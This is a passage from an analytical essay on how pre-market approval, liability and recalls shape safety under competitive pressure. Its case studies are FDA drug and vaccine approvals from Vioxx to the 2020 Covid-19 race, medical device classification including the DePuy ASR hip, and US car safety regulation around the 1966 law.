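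Surveillance matters most for drugs approved on early evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has granted some drugs accelerated approval based on a sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is likely to predict a real benefit. Companies must then confirm the benefit. Of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, 36 later needed a safety action and two left the market for safety reasons, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. Most of the actions were new warnings, which a working surveillance system should produce.

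### Faster reviews and fewer trials in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, launched a voucher programme that promised decisions in one to two months. Vouchers went to products that served one of five national priorities, and companies could not sell their vouchers (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). A council that included political appointees oversaw the reviews. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*).

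The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the products by November 2026. It has awarded none since Makary left in May. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had quietly shelved the programme and was not acting on new applications (BioSpace, *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). The FDA says the work continues. Nine remaining products may return to the standard schedule of 10 to 12 months (Psychiatric Times, *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*).

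The 1992 deadlines shortened the wait for every company, but a voucher could put one company eight months or more ahead of a rival that applied on the same day, a longer lead than Celebrex had over Vioxx. Being first would then depend on winning the agency's favour as well as on working quickly.

A second change reduced the evidence that companies normally need for approval. The FDA used to expect two pivotal trials, which are large controlled studies meant to prove that a drug works. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one such trial plus supporting evidence would normally be enough. The law had allowed this since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, and practice had already moved far in that direction. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most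 common number of studies behind an approval was one. The new default matters most for drugs outside cancer and rare diseases, because two trials were still usual for those drugs. Al-Faruque's (2026) *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial and a one in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two independent trials. Prasad and Makary reply that a second trial is only one way to gain confidence, alongside knowledge of how the drug works and data collected after approval. For safety, the number of trials matters less than their size and length. VIGOR alone revealed more about Vioxx than all the short trials before approval, so the new policy could even help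 if companies spent the savings on a bigger single trial. But the policy doesn't require them to, and a company racing a rival would have good reason to finish sooner instead.

In September 2026 the FDA also launched a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

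### The four measures

FDA review delayed each drug by about six months, on top of the years of trials that approval required. The 1992 deadlines had sharply cut review delays for the whole industry.

The FDA's demands led to more testing, but of the benefits the companies wanted to claim. The agency would not let them claim that their drugs were safer for the stomach without proof, so Merck had a reason to pay for VIGOR, which revealed the heart risk by accident. Merck had no similar reason to pay for a trial of the heart risk, because the results could only have hurt sales.

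The first drug to market earned a little more than the second, and nothing in the approval process changed that. Liability cost Merck much more than its late start. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, roughly two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American lawsuits. The settlement came three years after the withdrawal, too late to influence how Merck had tested or promoted the drug, though it may have made other companies more careful.

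Pre-market approval did not protect the public from Vioxx. Even the lower estimates attribute tens of thousands of heart attacks and strokes to the drug, and most of the people affected probably took it after June 2000, when the FDA already had the VIGOR results. A rule requiring a quick decision on new safety evidence would have helped them more than a slower review in 1999.

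## The Covid-19 vaccine race of 2020

The FDA's review deadlines for drugs like Vioxx came from a law that applied to every company, but in the autumn of 2020 the pressure on the agency came from the White House, which wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. By October, more than 180 experimental vaccines were in development and ten had reached phase 3 trials, according to BIO (2020), the American biotechnology trade body. The FDA told companies to follow their trial participants for a median of two months after the last dose. It authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on 11 December.

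### What being first was worth

Governments everywhere wanted doses at once, so the first company with a working vaccine could expect to sell all it could make. An early vaccine can also hinder the testing of later ones, because people are less willing to risk getting a placebo when a working vaccine is available. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020), FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber warned that researchers might be unable to evaluate better vaccines if trials lost their placebo groups.

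Governments reduced the penalty for losing the race by ordering doses from several companies in advance. If such orders raised second place in the worked example from 40 to 90, a tie would be worth 95, and a firm would gain only 5 by getting a year ahead of its rival. That is less than the 10 it could expect to lose by skipping the hidden test, so both firms would run every test even without a rule. The real orders probably didn't make second place that attractive. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, repeatedly suggested that his company might have trial results by late October, so he evidently still valued speed.

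### Emergency authorisation

In a public health emergency, the FDA can allow the use of an unapproved product. The disease must be serious, there must be no adequate approved alternative, and the product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. The evidence only has to make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". In October 2020 the agency issued nonbinding guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), on how it would apply this test to vaccines.

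| | Emergency law | October 2020 guidance | Full approval of a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of benefit | Reasonable to believe it may work | At least one phase 3 trial, with at least 50% fewer cases than on a placebo | The same 50% minimum for Covid-19 vaccines |
| Safety follow-up | No set period | Median of two months after the last dose | Usually at least six months |
| People vaccinated in trials | No set number | Well over 3,000, followed for at least a month | Typically at least 3,000 |

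The FDA had already used its emergency powers on weak evidence. In March it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 patients, and in June it revoked the authorisation because the drug was ineffective and possibly dangerous. In August, the day before the Republican convention, it authorised plasma from recovered patients. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people. He was citing a 35% relative reduction in deaths, which would save three or four of every 100 patients if ten would otherwise die. Hahn corrected himself the next day.

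People who get a vaccine are mostly healthy, so they have less to gain than hospital patients and more reason to worry about side effects. By September, polls showed growing distrust of the first Covid-19 vaccines, according to *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020).

### The pledge and the two-month rule

On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, jointly pledged to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The trial had to meet the requirements of "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA", according to BioNTech's *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science* (2020). The Wall Street Journal called this an unusual joint move among rivals, as quoted in KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers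 Band Together For Safety Pledge*.

The FDA had chosen its two-month rule over the summer and told the companies informally while they were designing their trials. A median of two months means at least half of the vaccinated participants have been followed for that long. Krause and Gruber explained that reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine usually begin within six weeks, so two months gives doctors time to notice and examine them. The second month might also show whether protection was fading, since early antibodies peak within about four weeks.

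In September the agency sent its draft guidance to the White House, which refused to release it. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, that Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and other officials had objected to the 60-day requirement. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move". WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reported that an official had told the Associated Press there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement. Another official said Meadows worried only that new rules mid-trial would confuse the companies. This is hard to believe, because the companies already knew the rule. BIO, Johnson & Johnson and Merck all asked the government to publish the guidance.

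On 6 October the FDA put a condensed version of the guidance in the appendix to a briefing document for its outside vaccine advisers, and gave the White House about an hour's notice. Meadows approved the full guidance later that day. Trump called the guidance "another political hit job" that would make it harder to approve vaccines before the election.

Other critics thought the rule was too weak. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of data on effectiveness, and 62 medical experts asked the FDA for stricter monitoring, according to CenterWatch's *Medical Experts Urge FDA to be Tougher on COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Monitoring*. The FDA's advisers met on 22 October and broadly agreed that the agency should not go below its guidance, and some thought two months was too short (FDA, 2020).

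### From the trials to December

Pfizer's phase 3 trial began in late July with a target of 30,000 participants, which the company raised to 44,000 in September. It estimated that it had enrolled 30,000 by the third week of that month, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020). At that pace, the participant halfway through the eventual total joined in early September, got a second dose three weeks later and reached two months of follow-up in late November. Pfizer applied on 20 November, so the rule probably determined the date. If the rule had required a median of one month, Pfizer could perhaps have applied in late October, provided enough participants had caught Covid-19 by then to show that the vaccine worked. The FDA took three weeks to review the application, so authorisation would probably still have come after the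 election.

The trial eventually injected 43,448 people, half of them with a placebo, at 152 sites, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of the vaccines' development. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*, another review, reports eight cases of Covid-19 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 95%. Moderna's trial had 30,000 participants and found an efficacy of 94.1%, according to *mRNA-Based Vaccine for COVID-19*.

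Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December. The FDA's advisers discussed it in public on 10 December, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorise it. The next day Meadows called to demand speed and made a remark that Hahn thought might be about his job. The press reported that Meadows had told Hahn to authorise the vaccine by the end of the day or resign. The FDA authorised it that day, and authorised Moderna's vaccine by the end of the month.

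### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to the two-month rule is that people died of Covid-19 while the companies were collecting data. In the United States, vaccination saved about 241,000 lives between 12 December 2020 and 30 June 2021, an average of about 36,000 a month, according to *Estimating COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Following the US Vaccination Campaigns*, a modelling study. Two studies of Brazil directly estimated the effect of starting vaccination earlier. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* found that an earlier start could have saved 47,000 more lives among people over 60. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* found that starting 30 days earlier could have prevented about 31,700 deaths in Rio de Janeiro alone.

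None of these figures measures how many deaths the FDA's rule caused. The Brazilian studies examine how soon a government began vaccinating and how quickly it proceeded, which also depends on buying and delivering doses. The American average could overstate the effect of one month's delay, because doses are scarce at the start of a campaign and earlier authorisation helps only to the extent that factories have doses to ship. It could also understate the effect, because the first doses usually go to the people most likely to die. A month's delay probably caused at least thousands of deaths, and may have caused tens of thousands.

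The objection looks stronger in hindsight, because the extra weeks produced no reason to refuse either vaccine. The FDA could also have considered a narrower authorisation. Its guidance set a standard for vaccinating millions of healthy people, though the agency said in it that it would take the target population into account. For a nursing home in the middle of an outbreak, one month of data might have been enough.

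Krause and Gruber replied that a shorter period could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorisation. In the American model, vaccinating at half the pace would have led to about 77,000 more deaths. If deaths rise in proportion, distrust would have had to slow vaccination by roughly a quarter to cause as many deaths as the 36,000 from a month's delay. Their argument therefore holds only if a hurried authorisation would have deterred a large share of the people ready to be vaccinated. That was possible in the autumn of 2020, after the hydroxychloroquine and plasma episodes, but the two-month rule applied to the whole country, so there is no comparison group to show how many people it persuaded. Distrust also matters less at the start of a campaign, when there are fewer doses than volunteers.

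### Whether the pledge shows that a gate protects careful firms

The two firms in the worked example couldn't rely on a promise to test, but the nine companies seem to have kept theirs. This is partly because they promised to meet the regulators' requirements, which were mostly mandatory already. The pledge went further only if the White House forced the FDA to accept less, because the companies had said publicly that they wouldn't apply without a full trial. The FDA kept its standard, so we don't know whether they would have kept their promise under a weaker one.

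The companies also had their own reasons to avoid looking hasty. Daniel Carpenter, who studies approval regulation, told Kaplan and colleagues that few people in industry would want to seem to be "pushing for a product on the president's timeline". People won't take a vaccine they distrust, and the FDA expected that problems with one Covid-19 vaccine could damage confidence in vaccines generally. A hasty company could therefore hurt its careful rivals as well as itself, whereas in the worked example a firm that skips a test harms its rival only by reaching the market first.

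When the nine signatories made the pledge, only three companies had begun a phase 3 trial in the United States, so most of them gave up nothing by promising not to apply before finishing one. The promise restricted the leaders most, including Pfizer. Politico reported in October that the drug industry was working with the White House against the stricter rules. Bourla answered that Pfizer had never discussed the rules with the White House and never would.

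The rule protected a careful company from an American rival that wanted to apply with a few weeks of data, because the FDA would have refused the application. The companies seem to have valued this, since they asked the government to publish the rule even though a vague rule might have let one of them apply sooner. But such protection depends on every company believing that the regulator won't give way, and the White House was giving them reason to doubt it.

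The FDA's rule also did not restrict companies selling elsewhere. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial, and China approved vaccines early for limited use. Neither decision made the FDA lower its standard, which companies still had to meet to sell in the United States.

### The four measures

The two-month rule probably delayed Pfizer's application by up to a month, and the FDA's review added three weeks. Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the FDA did. The White House blocked the guidance, but this probably made little difference to the launch date because the companies were already following the rule.

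The rule made companies watch participants for longer before applying. It had less effect on the size of the trials, which were far larger than the guidance required because researchers needed enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. The FDA also wanted companies to keep their placebo groups after authorisation, but *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* reports that those volunteers would be vaccinated too, which ruled out a long-term comparison. Emergency authorisation therefore moved some testing earlier but limited later testing.

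Pfizer beat Moderna by less than three weeks. The FDA's rule didn't reduce the reward for that lead, though advance orders probably did.

The trials could show that the vaccines prevented far more illness than they caused, but they could not reliably detect very rare reactions. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, so a reaction affecting one person in 100,000 would probably not have appeared, however long the company waited. Detecting reactions that rare depended on surveillance after authorisation, which the FDA required companies to plan for. Covid-19 itself was a more certain harm to people who would have taken a vaccine in November if one had been available.

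## Medical devices: what happened when the gate was raised or lowered

Unlike the Covid-19 vaccines, medical devices face approval requirements that vary in strictness, which allows comparisons between them. The FDA requires clinical evidence for some devices, a comparison with an older product for others and very little for the rest. It has also moved some kinds of device from one group to another.

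### Three classes

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, after several well-publicised failures. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I contains simple products such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers only have to register with the agency. Makers of most Class II devices must show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, a process called 510(k) clearance after a section of the law. Class III contains the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, and makes up about 2% of device types. These devices generally need full approval, based on clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

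Clearance is a weaker gate than approval because it tests a device's similarity to an older one. The older device may never have gone through a clinical trial, and may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. Clearance is also much cheaper. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which put their average FDA-related costs at $24 million for clearance and $75 million for approval. The companies reported these figures themselves and had an interest in making the process look expensive.

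Under the 1976 law, makers of device types already on sale when it passed could keep using clearance until the FDA formally demanded full applications, even if the agency had put those types in Class III. For some types, the FDA took decades to make that demand.

### The first device of its kind

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waits 34%, or 7.2 months, longer than the next one. The working paper covered 847 approvals in 249 device categories from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

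New technology explains little of the delay. The FDA sometimes opens a new category for a modified version of a familiar device, such as an implanted defibrillator with two electrodes in the heart instead of one, and the first device in such a category still waited longer. Uncertainty about the FDA's criteria seems to have mattered more. For nine kinds of device, the agency published its criteria only after it had approved several products, and later applicants then waited about 40% less. Later companies also benefit from the questions that the first company has already settled with the agency.

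Stern's 2014 dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, which contains an earlier version of the study, estimated that the delay equals 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. That implies a lead of about three to four years over the next company. She put the loss at about 8% of the product's lifetime revenue.

This is better evidence than the drug or aircraft cases that a gate can make being first less valuable, but the effect is small. If first place in the worked example were worth 92 instead of 100, and the two firms still split the total evenly in a tie, a firm would run the hidden test if its loss from skipping it exceeded 26, compared with 30 before. That loss is only 10, so both firms would still skip the test.

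The delay could also make each company prefer to let a rival go first rather than race. A longer wait is harder on a company that is short of money, and Stern found that among makers of heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

Her comparison has limits. Companies choose whether to go first, so pioneers may differ from followers in ways the data don't record, such as how well they prepare an application. Every device in the sample also went through full approval, so the results can't show how the race would have gone without that requirement.

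### Devices that moved to a lighter class

Rogers studied device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class. He used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a reclassified type with the change over the same years in similar types that kept their class. In 1994, for example, the FDA announced that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, but it left extended-wear lenses in Class III. The decision had taken about ten years, so companies would have struggled to predict its timing. The reclassified and comparison types followed similar trends before the reclassifications, which makes it more likely that the later differences came from the change in class.

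He examined 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger number that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. The table gives his estimates, which compare these device types with closely matched ones.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up 141% | Up about 62%, but possibly by chance |
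| New firms filing patents | Up 164% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down about 27% |
| Reported hospitalisations per device type | About 3.0 more a year | About 1.8 fewer a year |
| Reported deaths per device type | About 0.9 more a year, but possibly by chance | About 0.4 fewer a year, but possibly by chance |

Rogers describes the price change as a 32% fall, but his figure is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to a fall of about 27%. When human coders rather than a language model matched devices to procedures, the fall was about 13%.

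The move from Class III to Class II attracted many newcomers. A typical device type drew a first-time applicant to the FDA about once every 14 years before the move and about once every two years after it. Applications from the least experienced companies rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Some of the increase was immediate, probably because companies already had finished products, including some on sale in Europe, that had not been worth taking through full approval.

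Rogers concludes that serious harm did not systematically increase after these moves, but his figures leave room for doubt. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from an average of only 0.25. An alternative statistical method gives a similar rise relative to all three of his comparison groups, and in each case the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. More patients were probably using the devices, so the risk to each patient may not have changed, but Rogers had usage data for only three of the 12 types, too few to check.

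The evidence on safety is more favourable for devices that moved from Class II to Class I. Their fall of 1.8 hospitalisations a year is relative to the comparison devices. It is larger than their previous average of 0.14 a year only because reports about the comparison devices increased. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first of these moves took effect. However, Rogers found a similar pattern in reports from other sources. About seven years after the moves, recalls of the reclassified devices also fell below those of the comparison group.

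### Liability as a replacement for the gate

Rogers attributes the safety gains mainly to lawsuits. In the early 1990s, a company could often defend itself in court by citing its device's FDA clearance. Once the device moved to Class I, the company lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. He found that safety improved more at large companies, which fits the theory that liability does less to deter firms too poor to pay damages.

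The FDA provided a second test in 2015, when it moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most of their makers had already lost the legal defence. Innovation and market entry rose, but safety did not measurably change. This counts against the alternative explanation in Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), that innovation itself makes devices safer and that substantial equivalence ties companies to outdated designs.

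The timing of the earlier moves is a problem for the liability explanation. In 1996, the year the first group moved to Class I, the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the defence for Class II devices generally. Devices that stayed in Class II therefore lost much of their protection too, although liability may still explain part of the difference.

### The DePuy ASR hip

A replacement hip has a ball that turns in a cup. Surgeons usually pair a metal or ceramic ball with a plastic lining, which wears down over the years. A larger ball is less likely to slip out of the cup, but it leaves less room for the plastic. By the early 2000s, several companies were selling large metal balls that moved directly against metal cups, and marketing them to younger, more active patients. One of the best known was the Birmingham hip, a British resurfacing implant that caps the top of the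 thigh bone instead of replacing it. Smith & Nephew acquired the design in 2004.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR resurfacing implant outside the United States in 2003. It also made the ASR XL, which used the same cup with a ball on a stem fixed inside the thigh bone. In the United States, resurfacing implants needed full approval. Metal-on-metal hips with stems had been on sale before 1976 and could still use clearance, although the FDA classed them as high-risk.

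The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. Researchers writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013 traced the chain of comparisons behind that clearance through dozens of earlier devices, back to metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. The Birmingham resurfacing implant won full approval in 2006, with data from patients in Britain. In 2009 the FDA refused to approve DePuy's own resurfacing implant because the company's evidence did not show that it was safe and effective, the New York Times later reported. At the time, American surgeons were implanting the ASR XL, which had the same cup.

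DePuy's cup was shallower than most of its rivals', so a small positioning error could make the ball press on the rim. The metal surfaces then shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which damaged the surrounding muscle and bone. Australia's national register of joint replacements showed that unusually many ASR resurfacing implants were failing, and DePuy withdrew the ASR there in December 2009. The United States had no comparable national register.

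DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010, citing British data that showed surgeons had to replace about 12% of the resurfacing implants and 13% of the ASR XLs within five years. The usual rate for hip replacements was around 3%. About 93,000 people had received an ASR, more than a third of them in the United States. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American lawsuits.

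Competition probably encouraged this, since most of the large hip makers had a big metal ball on sale within a few years. But DePuy did not have to skip any required test to keep up, because the lighter review allowed it to sell a stemmed hip without a trial. A rival that ran a trial voluntarily would have fallen behind. Full approval might also have missed the fault if the trial had been short, because the failures accumulated over several years.

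### How both results can be true

Johnson & Johnson's hip implant is hard to reconcile with the idea that liability can replace pre-market approval. The company could afford to pay damages, and by 2005 clearance gave it little protection from lawsuits, so Rogers's theory implies that it should have been among the most careful. But liability deters a company only from harm it expects, and the first lawsuits over a hip implant may come years after thousands of patients have received it.

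Rogers's results also don't apply directly to the ASR, because the FDA had never moved metal-on-metal hips to a lower class and they weren't among his cases. The nearest equivalent in his data is the move from Class III to Class II, where reported hospitalisations rose. The safety gains came from lower-risk products such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, whose faults are easier to notice than slow metal wear inside a hip. Stern's sample doesn't cover the ASR either, because it left out high-risk devices that reached the market through clearance.

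Rogers offers another way to reconcile the two. He argues that reclassification is safer for older device types because companies and regulators already know how they fail. He estimates that a move from Class III to Class II stops increasing the share of serious incidents once a device type is about 30 years old. This rule would have failed for the ASR, because metal-on-metal hips were at least 40 years old in 2005 but the ASR's large ball and shallow cup were new. The age of a device type is a poor guide when a new design can be cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one.

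Other evidence also suggests that strict testing of high-risk devices is worthwhile. Grennan and Town (2020, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*) compared American rules with the looser European ones and found that buyers learned valuable information from the extra American testing. In their model, the American requirements were close to the best level, while Europe would have gained from more testing. They estimated that better post-market surveillance could add further benefits.

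### The four measures

Full approval delayed launches, and the first company in a category waited longest. The rush of applications after devices left Class III suggests that full approval had also kept some finished products off the market. Clearance delayed the ASR XL much less, and the device reached American patients, while DePuy's resurfacing implant never won approval.

Manufacturers did more testing where the FDA required full approval. For the ASR XL, the agency accepted a comparison with older hip implants, and DePuy had no competitive reason to run a trial that the FDA didn't require.

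The approval process both reduced and increased the reward for being first. Pioneers in Stern's study lost about 7 months to it, which made their lead less valuable. But Rogers found that it also kept many newcomers out, which protected companies that had already got through. Neither study measures the net effect.

Relaxing approval requirements seems to have done little harm for simple, familiar devices, and may have made some of them safer. The evidence for high-risk devices is less reassuring. The FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal hip implants with stems until 2016, 40 years after the law put devices under its control and almost six years after the ASR recall.

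## American cars before and after the 1966 safety law

American carmakers have never needed anyone's approval of a car's safety before selling it. Until the 1960s they competed with no safety regulator and almost no federal safety rules. In 1966 Congress created an agency that could set safety standards and have faulty cars recalled, but left carmakers to certify that their own cars met the standards.

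### Style, horsepower and a failed agreement

In the 1950s General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler restyled their cars almost every year and competed on engine power. EBSCO dates the horsepower race from Oldsmobile's 1949 V8 engine, and by 1956 about 80% of buyers chose a V8. Carmakers paid much less attention to what happened in a crash. In *The Safe Car You Can't Buy* (1959), Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, listed doors that flew open on impact, poorly secured seats and pointed knobs on instrument panels. He argued that people would always drive erratically at times, so designers should concentrate on what injured people in crashes.

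Ford tried to sell safety in its 1956 models. It gave every car stronger door latches and a steering wheel that did less damage to the driver's chest, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet, GM's largest brand, then outsold Ford by a wider margin than the year before, and Detroit's carmakers concluded that safety didn't sell. One model year is poor evidence for that, since Chevrolet also had a popular new V8. But a carmaker that believed safety didn't sell had little reason to spend money on it unless its rivals had to as well.

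In June 1957 the Automobile Manufacturers Association voted unanimously to stop advertising speed and to withdraw from stock-car racing. *Time* magazine thought the companies were tired of the expense. According to Sports Illustrated's *Still Burning Up the Sand* (1958), they were also tired of questions from Congress and feared a legal limit on horsepower. At first they kept their word in public. Detroit had sent large groups of engineers and publicity men to the Daytona speed trials in 1957, but only about three company men came in 1958.

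The companies soon found ways around the agreement, such as selling racing parts as optional equipment. In June 1962 Henry Ford II, who led both Ford and the association, said that some car divisions, including his own, had interpreted the agreement "more and more freely", as quoted in Speed Sport's *NASCAR In 1962*. Time reported that by the spring of 1963 Ford was openly defying the agreement and winning races.

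The promise had the same weakness as the one in the worked example, because a company that broke it took sales from those that kept it. No one could punish a company for doing so, and the threat of a law had faded. The agreement also covered only promotion, so even full compliance would not have made the cars slower, and engines kept getting more powerful while it was in force.

### The Corvair

Chevrolet developed the Corvair, a small car with its engine in the back, partly in response to the Volkswagen Beetle. By the middle of 1958 Ford and Chrysler were preparing small cars of their own. Ate Up With Motor's *Contrary Compact*, a history of the Corvair, reports that Chevrolet's sales staff then pressed its engineers to cut costs and that the company dropped several features at the last minute. The car went on sale on 2 October 1959, about a week before Ford's Falcon.

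One of the discarded parts was a front anti-roll bar, which mattered because of the rear suspension. Each rear wheel was fixed at a right angle to its half-shaft, the rod that drove it, and the half-shaft hinged only at its inner end. In a hard turn, the outer half-shaft could drop below its hinge and lever up the back of the car. The wheel then tilted under the body and suddenly lost its grip, so the tail swung out. Nearly 64% of the car's weight rested on the rear wheels, which made this more likely. An untrained driver's instinctive reaction could make it worse.

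The bar would have made the front tyres lose grip first, so a driver who cornered too fast would have run wide instead of spinning. As a cheaper substitute, Chevrolet told owners to inflate the front tyres to 15 pounds per square inch and the rear to 26. Few owners did, and the low pressure cut the front tyres' load capacity by 40%.

The Truth About Cars' *Horseshoe Nails, The Rhythm of History, and General Motors* (2014) puts the cost of the bar at $5. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, put it at $15, according to Indie Auto's *DeLorean’s book is still one of best critiques of General Motors* (2013). Either figure is less than 1% of the Corvair's $2,038 base price. The cheapest Falcon cost over $120 less, so leaving out the bar did little to close the gap.

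But restoring the bar might not have fixed the problem. Pontiac's Tempest used a version of the same suspension, and the car lost grip just as abruptly even though most Tempests had a front bar.

GM had some warning. One of its engineers, Maurice Olley, wrote in 1953 that rear-engined cars with this type of suspension were "a poor bargain" as makers then built them, according to Automobile and American Life's *distortion and failure to tell truth* (2016). Time's *Tales of the 14th Floor* reported DeLorean's later claim that the head of engineering, Charles Chayne, had opposed the Corvair as unsafe before it went on sale, and that Chayne's superiors told him to shut up or find another job. DeLorean's account is less reliable than Olley's paper, because he wrote it after leaving the company and had been a senior engineer at Pontiac when it sold the Tempest.

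Chevrolet offered a better suspension as an option on the Corvair from 1962 and made the anti-roll bar standard in 1964. By 1965 it faced more than 100 lawsuits over Corvair accidents, and that year's Corvair had a completely new rear suspension.

In 1970 Nader asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the 1966 law, to examine the early Corvairs. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) compared a 1963 Corvair with five other cars. The agency's engineers concluded that the Corvair was no more likely than some contemporary cars to go out of control, and that it rolled over about as often as other light American cars. The change in its behaviour began only when the sideways force in a turn reached about 0.4 times the force of gravity. Earlier GM research had found that drivers facing a sudden obstacle rarely turn hard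 enough to exceed 0.3.

Nader called the study "shoddy", according to *This Day In History*. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* objects more specifically that NHTSA tested every car fully loaded, which pressed down the Corvair's rear springs and corrected the tilt of its wheels. In 1960 the racing driver Jerry Titus had eliminated the sudden breakaway by putting about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver's seat. If this explanation is right, NHTSA's engineers tested the car in the condition in which it handled best. They also acknowledged that no one had checked their test methods against real driving.

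The Corvair was probably no deadlier than its rivals on average, but a driver alone in one had reason to fear a sudden swerve. An approval requirement in 1959 probably wouldn't have caught this problem, because even in 1972 researchers hadn't agreed how to test a car's handling and there was no federal standard for it.

### The 1966 law

Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965 and devoted its first chapter to GM's Corvair. GM hired private investigators to look for discreditable facts about him, as Pop History Dig recounts. In March 1966 its president, James Roche, admitted this and apologised before a Senate subcommittee. The scandal helped Congress pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year, with no votes against it.

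The act told the new agency to write safety standards for all new cars. A standard had to be "practicable", stated in objective terms, and necessary for safety. Congress expected the agency to treat cost as secondary and to force companies to develop equipment they wouldn't have offered otherwise.

Under the 1966 law, carmakers certify their own cars without submitting designs to NHTSA for approval. The maker fixes a label to each car stating that it meets every standard in force, and can choose its own evidence, from crash tests to engineering calculations. NHTSA buys a sample of cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them. If a model fails, the maker must recall it and may have to pay a penalty.

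The agency can also demand a recall for a safety defect that violates no standard. Under the act, a company that met a standard could still be liable for injuries, so carmakers never had the full protection from liability that would have made the firms in the worked example careless.

### Why recalls overtook standards

Mashaw and Harfst argue in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress got the opposite of what it intended. It added the recall power almost as an afterthought, but by the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped writing major new standards and relied on recalls instead.

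They blame the courts first. A company could challenge a standard before anyone had to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases decided from 1968 to 1978. Two of the losses were over its most ambitious rules, on antilock brakes and on passive restraints, which protect people without their having to do anything. Judges wanted proof from real roads that new equipment was practicable, but companies had installed the equipment in hardly any cars.

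The FDA can wait while a drug company pays for the evidence, but NHTSA had to supply the evidence itself, against opposition from companies that profited from delay. Cars without the equipment stayed on sale in the meantime.

The courts were much more receptive to recalls. NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, without proving why or showing that anyone had been hurt. Manufacturers usually agreed to recalls before the agency issued a formal order.

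To comply with another rule, carmakers fitted 1974 models with an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front buckled up. Supporters estimated it might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. The same law strengthened recalls by making companies repair defects free of charge. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80.

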